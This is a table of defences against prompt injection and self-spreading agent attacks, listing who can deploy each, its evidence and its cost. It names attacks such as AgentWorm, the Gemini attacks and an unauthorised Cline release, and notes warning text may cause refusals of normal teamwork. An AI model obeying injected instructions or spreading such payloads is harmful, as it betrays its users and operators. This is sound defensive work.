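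| Boundary | Defence | Who can deploy it | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tags on messages | Developer of the agent system | Reduced spread in combination with other safeguards | Small change to the software |
| Agent | Warning paragraph | Anyone who writes the agent's instructions | Withstood more than 150 payloads on Claude Haiku 4.5; warnings did much less against AgentWorm | A few lines of text; possible refusals of normal teamwork |
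| Agent | RTW-A | Developer of the agent framework | Blocked all demonstrated chains on one framework | Fewer tools after reading outside text; size of the loss unknown |
| Application or device | Per-task permissions | Developer of the assistant; users and employers can disconnect applications | Limits actions whatever the wording; depends on how the software chooses tools | Redesign of the agent; some requests fail |
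| Application or device | Confirmation | Developer of the assistant | Google adopted it after the Gemini attacks but gave no success rate | Interruptions; careless approvals |
| Application or device | Fixed plan with checks on data (CaMeL) | Developer of the assistant | Completed 77% of tasks with a guarantee, against 84% without protection | Lost tasks; somebody must write the rules |
| User | Replication detection | Provider of the assistant or mail service | Caught every copy of one payload in the main test; untested against adapting attackers | 15,000 false alarms per million ordinary messages |
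| Application or user, through a pipeline | Provenance labels | Operators of all connected systems together | Part of RTW-A's tests on one framework, not of a test across a pipeline | Common standards; restricted use of unlabelled text |
| User, through published software | Checks before publication | Software projects and package registries | Would probably have stopped the unauthorised Cline release | Slower releases; upkeep of approved lists |
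| All | Training against injections | Developer of the model | GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and up to 3% in several indirect tests | Large amounts of computing; repeated training as attacks change |
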